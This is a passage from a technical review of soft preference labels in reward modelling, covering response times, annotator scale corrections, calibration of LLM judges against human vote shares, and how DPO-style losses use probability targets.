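Response times are most useful when nearly everyone makes the same choice, because the choices alone then give little information about how strong the preference is. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also finds that response times add information on pairs with strong preferences. They add almost nothing on closely matched pairs, where a soft target differs most from a hard label.

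A pair with only one choice also has only one response time, so a model must predict the average time from the content of the pair. Errors in that prediction would distort the estimated reward, but Sawarni and colleagues designed a loss that largely cancels the effect of small errors. They tested it on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images generated from text prompts, and it estimated rewards more accurately than training on choices alone. However, they simulated both the choices and the times with the drift-diffusion model, so the test shows how well the method works if people decide as the model assumes.

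*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) relaxes the model's assumptions and estimates only the ratio of the average choice to the average response time. This ratio can indicate strength of preference, but converting it to a probability requires another assumption about response times.

Response times are harder to interpret for text because an annotator might spend two minutes reading a page on the scattering of light and two seconds choosing. *ResponseRank* compares response times only within groups, such as pairs judged by the same annotator, to limit this problem. In simulations, it matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. On MultiPref, real response times did not improve the reward model. The researchers suggest that the recorded times were too noisy because annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference,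 assess separate qualities and justify their choices.

### Correcting for personal scales

Two people can use the same scale very differently, so one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators who rated the same outputs gave average scores of 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. The correlations between their scores were about 0.17, but correlation ignores differences in average level. Krippendorff's alpha, which counts those differences as disagreement, was 0.01, where zero means no better than chance. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, the share of each annotator's ratings at either end of the five-point scale ranged from 10 to 81 per cent.

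*PEBS* (Raj, 2026), a workshop paper, estimates a correction for each of 1,394 PRISM participants, who scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100. The correction is a line that converts a shared reward model's score into that participant's rating. Its slope shows how widely the participant spreads their ratings, and its offset shows how generous they are in general.

A line fitted to only a few ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls each person's slope and offset towards the population average. The weight on the person's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance between people and V is the sampling variance of that person's estimate. If τ² and V are equal, the result is halfway between the person's own estimate and the average.

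Fitting one line for everyone gave a typical error of 25.5 points on ratings not used for fitting. Fitting a separate line for each person reduced the error to 23.7 points, and pulling those lines towards the average reduced it to 23.3, 8.6 per cent below the single line's error. The method needed at least five ratings per person to improve on the single line, and it made predictions worse for 28 per cent of participants.

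Most of the improvement came from correcting the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.5 per cent. Correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7 per cent. But when the same person rates both responses in a pair, the offset cancels out of the difference, so the gain for preference margins could be much smaller than the overall reduction in error. A linear correction with a positive slope also keeps responses in the same order, and 68.3 per cent of pairs were ranked correctly both with and without the personal correction.

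Raj does report a 5.7 per cent lower Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs, but attributes the improvement to a minority of people with unusual offsets. This is puzzling, because offsets should cancel there too. On MultiPref, which records the strength of a preference only in coarse levels, the method reduced the error by only 0.5 per cent, although Raj's formula had predicted 18 per cent. Raj concludes that ratings of this kind need a different statistical model.

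### Checking and paying for care

Correcting for personal scales helps little if annotators aren't reading carefully. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume, much as Cai and Li do, that a careless annotator chooses at random on some pairs. Companies often check annotators against experts, but careful people can disagree with an expert about a matter of taste. The paper therefore proposes checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves.

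For example, suppose that on every pair 70 per cent of people, including experts, firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. On average, a careful annotator will match a randomly chosen expert 58 per cent of the time, and one who tosses a coin a fifth of the time will match 56 per cent of the time. If both answer the same questions twice, the careful annotator will repeat every choice and the other will repeat 82 per cent. Repeating questions therefore distinguishes the two annotators better than comparing them with experts, but this advantage mostly disappears if careful people waver. If everyone chooses A with probability 0.7 each time they don't toss a coin, the two annotators will repeat 58 and 55 per cent of their choices.

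Liu, Wang and colleagues also compare two ways to base pay on these checks. A company can give a fixed bonus to annotators who pass a threshold, or pay annotators in proportion to their average score. The researchers measure how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it knew exactly how careful each annotator was. With n checked answers, this shortfall shrinks as 1/n under proportional pay, but only as 1/√(n log n) under a fixed bonus. Going from 100 to 10,000 checks would reduce it about 100-fold under proportional pay and 14-fold under a fixed bonus.

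These are mathematical results about annotators who weigh pay against effort, and such annotators would also look for shortcuts. An annotator can be perfectly consistent with very little reading by always picking the longer response. Comparing annotators' answers might reveal this habit, but paying for agreement would again penalise those who sincerely hold minority views.

### Calibrating extra answers against votes

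Only strength ratings have predicted real votes in these studies, and nobody has shown what vote share a rating of "slightly better" represents. Response times helped in simulations but failed the one test on real preference data. Nobody has tested annotators' stated confidence, or their predictions of other people's votes, against vote shares on pairs of language-model responses.

A developer could run the missing test for strength ratings at modest cost. For each of 1,000 pairs rated "slightly better", the developer would ask one more randomly chosen person to pick a response. If 62 per cent chose the response that the first annotator slightly preferred, 0.62 would be the right soft target for that rating on average, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The same test would work for ranges of response time or stated confidence. If annotators use "slightly" differently, each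 would need a separate estimate, which would take many more votes.

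## How well reward models and model judges predict human votes

A developer who can't afford several human votes on every pair can use a reward model or a model judge to estimate the probability instead. The developer can check these estimates against human votes on a small sample, but how accurate they appear depends on the measure used.

### Calibration and accuracy on single pairs

A model is calibrated if, among the pairs to which it gives probability q, people choose the stated response a fraction q of the time. A calibrated model can still be wrong about individual pairs. If p is 0.9 for half the pairs in a dataset and 0.5 for the other half, a model that always predicts 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but off by 0.2 on every pair.

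*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a judge calibrated on one distribution of pairs may not be calibrated on another. For example, a judge that always answers 0.7 is calibrated on a dataset where p averages 0.7, but its answers would be 0.2 too high if the developer kept only the pairs with p = 0.5.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the n predictions into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of votes for the stated response. With n_k pairs in bin k,

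ECE = Σ (n_k/n) × |vote share in bin k − average prediction in bin k|.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction q and a single vote Y, which is 1 or 0. For a pair with true probability p, its expected value is

E[(q − Y)²] = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

No model can remove the term p(1 − p), so even exact predictions have a high Brier score on a dataset full of close choices. Across a whole dataset, the score also splits into three parts:

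Brier score = calibration term − resolution + p̄(1 − p̄).

Here p̄ is the average of p over all pairs. The calibration term is the average squared gap between a prediction and the vote share among the pairs that receive it. Resolution is the variance of those vote shares across predictions, so it measures how well the model separates clear choices from close ones. The table shows these measures for the imaginary dataset.

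| Predictions for the two halves | ECE | Typical error on a pair | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.170 |
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.175 |

The overconfident model in the last row would supply much better soft targets than the constant answer, but a developer who compared the two by ECE alone would choose the constant answer because its ECE is better.

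When researchers compare predictions with the vote share from m votes rather than with a single vote, the p(1 − p) term in the squared error shrinks to p(1 − p)/m, the sampling variance of that share. With ten votes, this term is at most 0.025.

Many researchers compare predictions with the majority label, which penalises accurate predictions of how people vote. If each of ten voters has a 0.7 probability of choosing A, the majority favours A in 95 per cent of the cases that don't end in a tie. A model that correctly predicts 0.7 for every such pair would therefore have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25, while one that predicts 0.95 would have an ECE of zero. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection, demonstrates the problem on the ChaosNLI dataset, and proposes measures that compare each prediction with the votes on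 the same item.

### Reading a probability from a model

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between a reward model's scores for two responses into a probability that one is preferred, but a single response's score can't be read as a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step for applications that need a probability. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues' *InfAlign* (2025) uses "calibrated reward" differently, to mean the chance that a response scores higher than one drawn from the reference model.

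There are three common ways to get a probability from a model judge. A developer can ask for a one-letter answer and read the scores, called logits, that the judge assigns to the tokens "A" and "B". With logits z_A and z_B, the probability of A is

e^(z_A)/(e^(z_A) + e^(z_B)) = σ(z_A − z_B),

so the difference between the logits plays the same role as a reward margin. This takes a single short computation, and *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) extends the formula to scales with more than two ratings.

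The developer can also ask the judge the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and count the answers. This lets the judge write out its reasoning before each choice, but takes more compute. The counts measure how much the judge's own answers vary, so a judge that consistently favours short explanations would choose A for the sky-blue pair every time, even if three people in ten prefer B.

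Finally, the developer can ask the judge to write down an estimate of a specific quantity, such as the share of adults who would prefer response A. Token probabilities and repeated samples usually come from asking which response is better, so they may be closer to the judge's confidence in its answer than to the share of people who would prefer that response.

### Correcting order bias and overconfidence

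Many judges favour either the first or the second response because of its position. A judge might give A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The standard remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results, which gives 0.65 here. But if the judge almost always chooses the second response, the average will be close to 0.5 whatever the responses contain. That average looks like an evenly split vote but gives no information about how people would vote.

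Temperature scaling corrects probabilities that are generally too extreme. The developer divides every logit difference or reward margin by the same number T, chosen to minimise the cross-entropy loss on a held-out set of labelled pairs. Setting T = 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1) and 0.99 becomes 0.91. The favoured response and the order of the pairs from clearest to closest stay the same, so temperature scaling can't help a judge that is confident about the wrong pairs.

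*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) applies the method to model judges that score each response. For Qwen3-32B, its best-calibrated judge, fitting the temperature lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 on comparisons where neither the human nor the judge reported a tie. *WildReward* (2026) uses a version called Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the scaled margin. If the pairs are in random order, that constant can account for a fixed preference for the first or second response.

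Histogram binning corrects a judge's predictions without assuming a shape for the error. The developer groups held-out pairs by the judge's prediction, then replaces every prediction in a group with the group's vote share. If a judge gives 400 pairs a probability between 0.9 and 1, and the predicted favourite gets 300 of the 400 votes, the corrected probability is 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.02. One vote on each pair is enough, but all the pairs in a group get the same target.

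Removing order bias may improve predictions only slightly. *OSCAR* (2026) estimates an overall score for each candidate from model judges' verdicts, using a method that allows for order effects. It then uses human votes on four-fifths of 80 prompts to convert score differences into probabilities, and predicts the votes on the rest. The cross-entropy loss was 0.561, compared with 0.569 for the simplest method tested and 0.693 for a coin toss.

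### Training judges to predict vote shares

A developer can also train a judge to predict the votes, instead of correcting its output afterward. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Judging with Confidence* with two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Few datasets have enough human votes on each pair, so the researchers used votes from a larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. Before each vote, they gave Gemini one of seven personas at random, such as a technical specialist, a safety advocate or an "everyday user". The everyday user had four times the weight of each of the other personas.

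The main results therefore show how well small models predict Gemini's votes, not people's. Some of the disagreement is also by design, because one persona prefers concise answers and another prefers depth. Such a pattern may be easier to learn than how real annotators will split.

The first training method, supervised fine-tuning, used 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. The researchers calculated each pair's vote share, wrote it as text, and trained the judge to reproduce that text. The second method, reinforcement learning, used 50,000 pairs with one vote each. The judge writes a probability s and receives the reward

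1 − (s − Y)²,

or zero if its output contains no readable number. This is the squared-error scoring rule from the previous section, so writing the true probability earns the most on average. The researchers also tried a logarithmic reward, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

Both methods used 50,000 votes in total. The test set had 1,000 pairs with ten Gemini votes each. The typical error in the table is the square root of the squared error, calculated with and without first subtracting 0.025, the most that sampling error could add to the squared error.

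| Source of the probability | Gemma: squared error | Gemma: typical error | Gemma: agreement with majority | Qwen: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, no reasoning | 0.1255 | 0.32–0.35 | 77.7% | 0.1823 |
| Stated number after reasoning | 0.1065 | 0.29–0.33 | 78.9% | 0.1571 |
| Ten repeated samples | 0.1248 | 0.32–0.35 | 78.5% | 0.1916 |
| Token probabilities | 0.1162 | 0.30–0.34 | 80.7% | 0.1775 |
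| Token probabilities with temperature scaling | 0.0839 | 0.24–0.29 | 80.7% | 0.1173 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0972 | 0.27–0.31 | 83.1% | 0.1143 |
| Reinforcement learning, squared-error reward | 0.0764 | 0.23–0.28 | 87.1% | 0.0893 |

Reinforcement learning lowered Gemma's squared error to 0.0764. Before this training, the error was between 0.1065 and 0.1255 when the model stated a number. The improvement is clear, but a typical error of 0.23 to 0.28 is still large. When the true probability is 0.7, a hard label of 1 is off by 0.3, which is only a little more.

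We can also compare the trained judge with collecting more votes from Gemini. If v is the average of p(1 − p) over the test pairs, a single vote has an expected squared error of v, and the judge's error after removing the sampling noise is 0.0764 − v/10. If two of Gemini's votes agree 73 per cent of the time, v is 0.135 and the judge is about as accurate as the average of two votes. If they agree more than about 86 per cent of the time, one vote is more accurate than the judge. We can't tell from the paper's results which case applies.

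Taking thirty samples from the untrained Gemma judge instead of ten reduced its squared error only from 0.1248 to 0.1217. Sampling noise adds an error inversely proportional to the number of samples, so these figures imply that unlimited samples would reduce the squared error to about 0.120. Most of the error therefore came from the difference between how Gemma tends to judge and how Gemini voted.

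Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, gave about 80 per cent of the improvement from Gemma's raw token probabilities to the best trained model, and about 70 per cent of the equivalent improvement for Qwen. On Gemma, it beat supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with the logarithmic reward, which had a squared error of 0.0934. But temperature scaling can't change which option the judge prefers, and training increased Gemma's agreement with the majority by more than six percentage points.

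Temperature scaling also had a slightly lower ECE than the best trained Gemma model (0.083 against 0.088), contrary to the paper's claim that its methods win on every measure. This difference is weak evidence for either method, because Li and colleagues calculated ECE against majority labels and left out ties. Squared error against vote shares is the better measure for comparing them.

### One vote on many pairs

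Li and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed number of votes, one vote on each of many pairs is better than ten votes on a tenth as many. This fits the theory in the earlier section on dividing a budget, because new pairs cost almost nothing here. However, the main comparison changes the training method as well as the data. Supervised fine-tuning treats the number as text, so when the target is 0.7, the loss for writing 0.1 need not be higher than for writing 0.6, whereas the reward in reinforcement learning depends on how far the number is from the target.

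For a fairer comparison, the researchers also trained Qwen by reinforcement learning on the 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. It did better than the untrained model but worse than the version trained on 50,000 pairs with one vote each, which suggests that the variety of pairs mattered. Some of the difference may still come from the amount of training, because one pass through 5,000 pairs gives a tenth as many updates as one pass through 50,000.

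Training also reduced order bias. The untrained Qwen, when asked for a number, favoured the same response in both orders on 50 per cent of pairs. Reinforcement learning raised this to 90 per cent. The average gap between its two probabilities for the same response fell from 0.35 to 0.10. That remaining gap is as large as many of the differences that soft targets are supposed to record, although the paper calls the result near-perfect.

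The size of that gap can be misleading because it shrinks whenever predictions move towards one half, and a judge that always answered 0.5 would have no gap. Temperature scaling reduced Gemma's gap from 0.19 to 0.12 without making its verdicts more consistent.

### Results on human labels

Li and colleagues also tested their judges on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 comparisons with three human votes each. Gemma trained with the squared-error reward matched the human majority on 73.2 per cent of them, compared with 66.5 per cent for GPT-4 in an earlier study. Their F1 scores, which here give equal weight to finding wins for A, wins for B and ties, were almost the same, at 0.622 for Gemma and 0.618 for GPT-4. Neither measure tests whether the judges can predict the size of the majority.

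One test compared judges' average predictions with the human preference rate on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Over 900 prompts, people preferred Gemma 1.0 to the newer Gemma 1.1 43.4% of the time. The trained judges came closer to this figure than the untrained one, but the closest prediction in the comparison was 36.6%, about 7 points too low. With 900 votes, the human figure has a standard error of under 2 points.

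That error is worrying because averaging over 900 prompts removes most random mistakes. What remains is a shared tendency to underrate one model's responses.

The trained judges also scored 45 to 47 per cent on JudgeBench, whose questions have verifiable answers, about the same as Gemini-1.5-pro. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that learning to predict disagreement did not harm judgement on factual questions. But their comparison doesn't include the same models' scores from before training, so it can't show whether the scores went up or down.

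### Why annotators split

A judge can predict a split vote only if something in the prompt or the responses makes disagreement likely. Zhang and colleagues looked for such causes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They developed a list of ten causes from 100 split pairs in each dataset, and a pair could have several. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that they could apply the list consistently.

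| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt can mean different things | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
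| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause in both datasets. In one MultiPref example, someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses have 356 and 53 words. This is the same kind of choice as the sky-blue pair, and a vote share is a sensible target for it. When annotators split because some of them missed a factual error, the developer would usually want a credence instead.

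Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their evidence is suggestive, but they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators, and they agreed with each other only moderately on what the causes were (kappa just under 0.6). An annotator may also have voted carelessly on a pair whose responses happen to differ in length.

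*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides disagreement over safety labels into failures to do the task properly, ambiguous instructions and differences in values. Better annotator training can help with the first and clearer instructions with the second, so a developer may want soft targets to preserve only differences in values. The researchers doubt that annotators can reliably explain their own choices, so they infer each annotator's rules from that person's labels. They admit that ambiguity is often hard to separate from a difference in values, because clarifying an instruction can mean choosing between values.

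### Whether models recognise split pairs

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a small reward margin indicates a divided vote. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B on each dataset, using either majority labels or every individual vote, and tested them on 500 other pairs. They measured AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and here is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with strongly divided votes gets a smaller margin than a randomly chosen pair without them.

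| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance for each response | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Distribution of ratings for each response | – | 0.648 |

The ordinary reward models did no better than guessing. Two larger public models scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref. If the test set had the same share of strongly divided pairs as the full dataset, it contained only about 55 of them. The standard error would then be about 0.04, so most of the values below 0.5 could be due to chance.

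Training on every vote made the model less confident. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, it gave the favourite an average probability of 0.67, down from 0.79 with majority labels. But it didn't learn which pairs deserved less confidence. Its predictions resemble the constant answer of 0.7 in the imaginary dataset, which was well calibrated but had no resolution. Unbiased targets are therefore not enough if the model can't learn from about 10,000 pairs what makes people disagree.

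A small margin can also mean that nearly everyone finds the responses equally good. The model trained on every MultiPref vote gave the favourite an average probability of 0.58 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. If the test counted such pairs as cases of agreement, their small margins would have lowered the AUROC.

To separate ties from splits, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that outputs a mean and a variance for each response. It treats an annotator's reward for the response as a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. If the draws for two responses differ by less than 0.5, the model predicts a tie. If they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, it predicts a slight preference for the response with the higher draw, and if they differ by more than 1.5, a strong one. When two responses have equal means, small variances usually produce ties, while large variances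 produce strong preferences in both directions.

This model identified the more popular response about as often as the ordinary ones, and its AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref is probably better than chance. But given one pair of responses that divided annotators and one that didn't, it would still rank the two pairs in the wrong order about 40% of the time. The best result, 0.648, came from a model that predicts the distribution of annotators' ratings for a response on a five-point scale. This approach requires ratings that most preference datasets don't have.

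Model judges had a similar problem. With a standard prompt that allows ties, a judge named a winner on 73.1 per cent of the MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed and 73.8 per cent of those where they disagreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6 and 57.3 per cent. The judge called ties more often when most annotators had, naming a winner on 42.6 per cent of those pairs in MultiPref and 51.9 per cent in HelpSteer2.

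Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call divided pairs a tie. That is reasonable for a 50–50 split, but when 70 per cent of people prefer A, naming A as the winner is also correct. The experiment recorded only the judge's verdicts, not its token probabilities, which might have been closer to one half on divided pairs.

The judge also showed consistent preferences on divided pairs. When one response complied with a request and the other refused, it favoured the one that complied in 68 per cent of cases and the refusal in 18 per cent. Among refusals, it preferred those that encouraged the user to seek professional help. Temperature scaling would weaken these preferences but not reverse them.

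### Whether reasoning helps

A model that can consider different readers' views might predict disagreement better. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 preferences, hate speech and emotions in online posts. They compared DeepSeek-R1 models with ordinary chat models, which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Developers had trained the R1 models by reinforcement learning to reason at length about problems with checkable answers, or had built them from the output of a model trained that way.

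The researchers measured the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual vote shares. They also calculated the correlation between p̂(1 − p̂) and the same quantity for the human votes, which shows whether a model predicts disagreement on the items where people disagreed. The table gives the HelpSteer2 results for stated probabilities, averaged over model sizes, with no examples in the prompt. The last row shows a much smaller model trained on human vote shares.

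| Model | Correlation, 1,000 random pairs | Average error, random pairs | Average error, 200 closely divided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, no reasoning | 0.143 | 0.254 | 0.272 |
| Chat models, step-by-step reasoning | 0.177 | 0.250 | 0.202 |
| DeepSeek-R1 models | 0.136 | 0.247 | 0.240 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.003 | 0.269 | 0.094 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped the chat models, mostly on closely divided pairs. Across all the datasets, the R1 models did worse than the chat models on closely divided items in 82 per cent of matched comparisons. Forcing the R1 models to reason for longer rarely made a significant difference. In a sample of 40 hate speech and emotion items, R1's reasoning usually rested on the assumption that everyone would apply the annotation guidelines in the same way, whereas the chat model's reasoning focused more on annotators' different backgrounds.

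The results on closely divided pairs are less informative than they look. The researchers selected pairs on which the minority had at least a third of the votes, so always answering 0.5 would give an average error of no more than 0.17. On HelpSteer2, every language model in the study did worse than that, and the best had an error of 0.18. ModernBERT's error was 0.094, but it may just have predicted values close to 0.5, since it could barely tell which of the random pairs would divide people.

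Selecting pairs based on a few noisy votes also penalises correct predictions. If 84 per cent of people prefer one response, five annotators will still split three to two about 18 per cent of the time, and a model that correctly predicts 0.84 will then appear to be wrong by at least 0.24. The random pairs are a fairer test, and on those all three kinds of language model had nearly the same average error.

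Asking the model for a probability worked much better than repeatedly sampling its answer. Stated probabilities had the higher correlation in 95 per cent of matched comparisons and were closer to the vote shares in 92.5 per cent. This is probably partly because Ni and colleagues asked for the most likely human label when sampling. A model that predicts the majority with high confidence will give the same label every time, even if it predicts a 60 to 40 vote. Consistent with this, sampling was better at predicting which side would win.

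Larger models were generally better at predicting disagreement, but size helped more with predicting the majority's choice. Adding five labelled examples to the prompt made vote-share predictions worse in every HelpSteer2 comparison, though it helped with hate speech. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models on hate speech and offensive language, and also found that prompts with examples often failed to capture the range of human judgements.

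### Tests of newer models

All of these models are old, and newer ones may predict votes better. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for probabilities, with extra reasoning turned off, and compared them with human vote shares. The tasks were to decide whether news sentences express an opinion and whether online comments are hate speech. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model and human distributions, which is zero when they are identical.

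| Model | News: probabilities | News: hard labels | Comments: probabilities | Comments: hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.157 | 0.294 | 0.268 | 0.293 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.130 | 0.259 | 0.178 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.162 | 0.303 | 0.280 | 0.332 |

The probabilities were closer to the votes than hard labels from the same outputs in all six cases. This is weak evidence, because a hard label can never match a split vote, and softening every label equally might have helped about as much. The news sentences provide better evidence. Among sentences that a model placed in the same category, more of the five annotators tended to choose that category when the model gave it a higher probability. This was true of sentences that the models classified as factual or as the writer's opinion, but not of those they classified as mixed.

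*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compares models' answers on legal-philosophical judgements with the labels of three annotators, and finds the models too hesitant rather than too decisive. In one of its two tasks, most models differed from an annotator most often by answering "Unknown/Hard to Say" where the annotator had chosen a side. The models also tended to hesitate on the same questions as the annotators. The difference from the MultiPref results may be due to the newer models, the subject or the wording of the options.

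Averaging several judges doesn't necessarily bring their predictions closer to human votes. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about responses that contain advertising, eight judges agreed with one another on 69 to 73 per cent of items, but their majority vote was less accurate than Qwen3-8B, a small judge trained on human preferences. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges are worth only two independent ones. The earlier formula for correlated votes gives the same result if the correlation between the judges' errors is about 0.44.

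A small number of human labels can be more useful than another judge. *DIAL* (2026) combines verdicts from 21 judges with human labels, after correcting for order bias. It performed well even with sets of labels that were often too small to give a finite estimate on their own. But the developer must choose whose labels to use. Jha measures judges against each group of annotators separately, because a judge that fits one group's votes may not fit another's.

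*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) instead tests the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, using questions that have one correct answer among four responses. This shows whether a reward model's confidence matches its accuracy, which is useful if its probabilities are meant as credences. The test does not show whether 70 per cent of people prefer a response when the model gives it a probability of 0.7.

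No published test seems to compare the probabilities of a leading 2026 model with repeated human votes on pairs of chatbot responses. MultiPref has enough votes for such a test. The main difficulty is that the dataset has been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen its labels in training.

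## How training losses use a soft target

The effect of a 0.7 estimate for the sky-blue pair on the language model depends on the training loss. Some losses move the reward margin to the value that matches the estimate and keep it there. Others keep raising the margin whatever the estimate is, and use the estimate only as a weight that sets how strongly to raise it. Losses of the second kind can work with much less accurate estimates.

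### One pair under three losses

In DPO, the reward margin h equals βu, where u is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of writing A rather than B. With a hard label for A, ordinary DPO minimises −log σ(h), so each training step pushes the margin up in proportion to 1 − σ(h).

Conservative DPO with a separate estimate p̂ for each pair is the same as DPO with the soft-target cross-entropy loss. Its gradient is proportional to p̂ − σ(h), so it is zero when h = log(p̂/(1 − p̂)). For the sky-blue pair, this value of h is 0.85.

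Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared error. In the form that Hu and colleagues give, the loss for a hard label in favour of A is (u − 1/(2β))². A vote for B reverses the sign of the target, so if annotators choose A with probability p̂, the average target is

p̂/(2β) − (1 − p̂)/(2β) = (2p̂ − 1)/(2β).

A squared error is lowest at the average, so the soft version of IPO uses that average as its target for u. With p̂ = 0.7 and β = 0.1, the target is 2, a reward margin of 0.2. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* prints the same loss with h in place of u, which would make the target for u ten times as large at this β.

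That paper's own method replaces the probability of the chosen response with a weighted geometric average of both responses, π(A)^p̂ × π(B)^(1 − p̂). For the rejected response it swaps the exponents. The researchers treat the constants that would normalise these averages as fixed and ignore them. After taking logarithms and subtracting, the loss becomes

−log σ((2p̂ − 1)h),

and each step changes the margin in proportion to (2p̂ − 1)[1 − σ((2p̂ − 1)h)]. This is positive whenever p̂ is above one half, so the loss has no finite target. Estimates of 0.7 and 0.9 both send the margin towards infinity, at different speeds.

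The table shows the push on the margin when p̂ is 0.7. The soft IPO column leaves out a constant factor of 2/β².

| Reward margin h | DPO with a hard label | Conservative DPO | Soft IPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.65 | 0.17 |
| 2.20 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −2.00 | 0.12 |
| 4.60 | 0.01 | −0.29 | −4.40 | 0.05 |

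Conservative and geometric DPO start with the same push and differ only once the margin has begun to grow. At large margins, geometric DPO pushes an uncertain pair harder than ordinary DPO does, because its loss equals the ordinary DPO loss with β lowered to (2p̂ − 1)β for that pair, and a lower β lets the model move further from the reference model. If we train on this pair alone, with the same β and learning rate, the geometric margin grows more slowly at first but overtakes the DPO margin when both reach about 3.

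The paper's theoretical guarantee for geometric DPO assumes that the geometric DPO margin is always 2p − 1 times the DPO margin. On a single pair, this is roughly true early in training and false later. In the paper's experiments, margins were smaller under geometric DPO than under DPO, so those runs probably ended in the early phase.

### Which losses need an accurate probability

The next table shows how the estimate changes the outcome at β = 0.1. For conservative DPO and soft IPO, the table gives the factor by which the odds of A against B rise at the minimum of the loss. For geometric DPO, whose loss has no minimum, it gives the weight 2p̂ − 1.

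| Estimate p̂ | Conservative DPO | Soft IPO | Geometric DPO (weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 4,800 | 7.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 1 million | 20 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 6 × 10¹² | 90 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 134 | 0.98 |

Conservative DPO is the most sensitive to errors in the estimate, especially near 1. If a judge's estimate is 0.99 when the true probability is 0.95, the final odds are wrong by a factor of about 15 million. This error matters little if training stops before the margin reaches either target. Under soft IPO, the same error changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, because the target is linear in p̂ and cannot exceed 1/(2β).

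Tuning β can compensate for some errors. If every logit difference from a judge is twice as large as it should be, doubling β gives conservative DPO the same final odds as the correct estimates. In geometric DPO, only the product of β and 2p̂ − 1 matters. A judge that outputs 0.9 where the truth is 0.7, and 0.7 where the truth is 0.6, doubles 2p̂ − 1 in both cases, so halving β restores the correct loss. Tuning can't correct errors that differ between similar pairs. Such errors change the final margin under conservative DPO and soft IPO, but under geometric DPO they change only which pairs get priority.

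Geometric DPO therefore needs a correct favourite and a rough ranking of pairs from clear to unclear. A wrong favourite is more harmful than an error in the ranking, because the loss never stops pushing the margin in the wrong direction.

The losses also differ when the estimated preference is evenly split (p̂ = 0.5). With geometric DPO, the pair has no effect on training, while conservative DPO trains the model to keep the reference model's odds of A against B. The 2024 paper describes the latter as an unnecessary constraint that forces the two likelihoods to be balanced, but it balances them only relative to the reference model. If the reference model wrote B nine times as often as A, the trained model would too.

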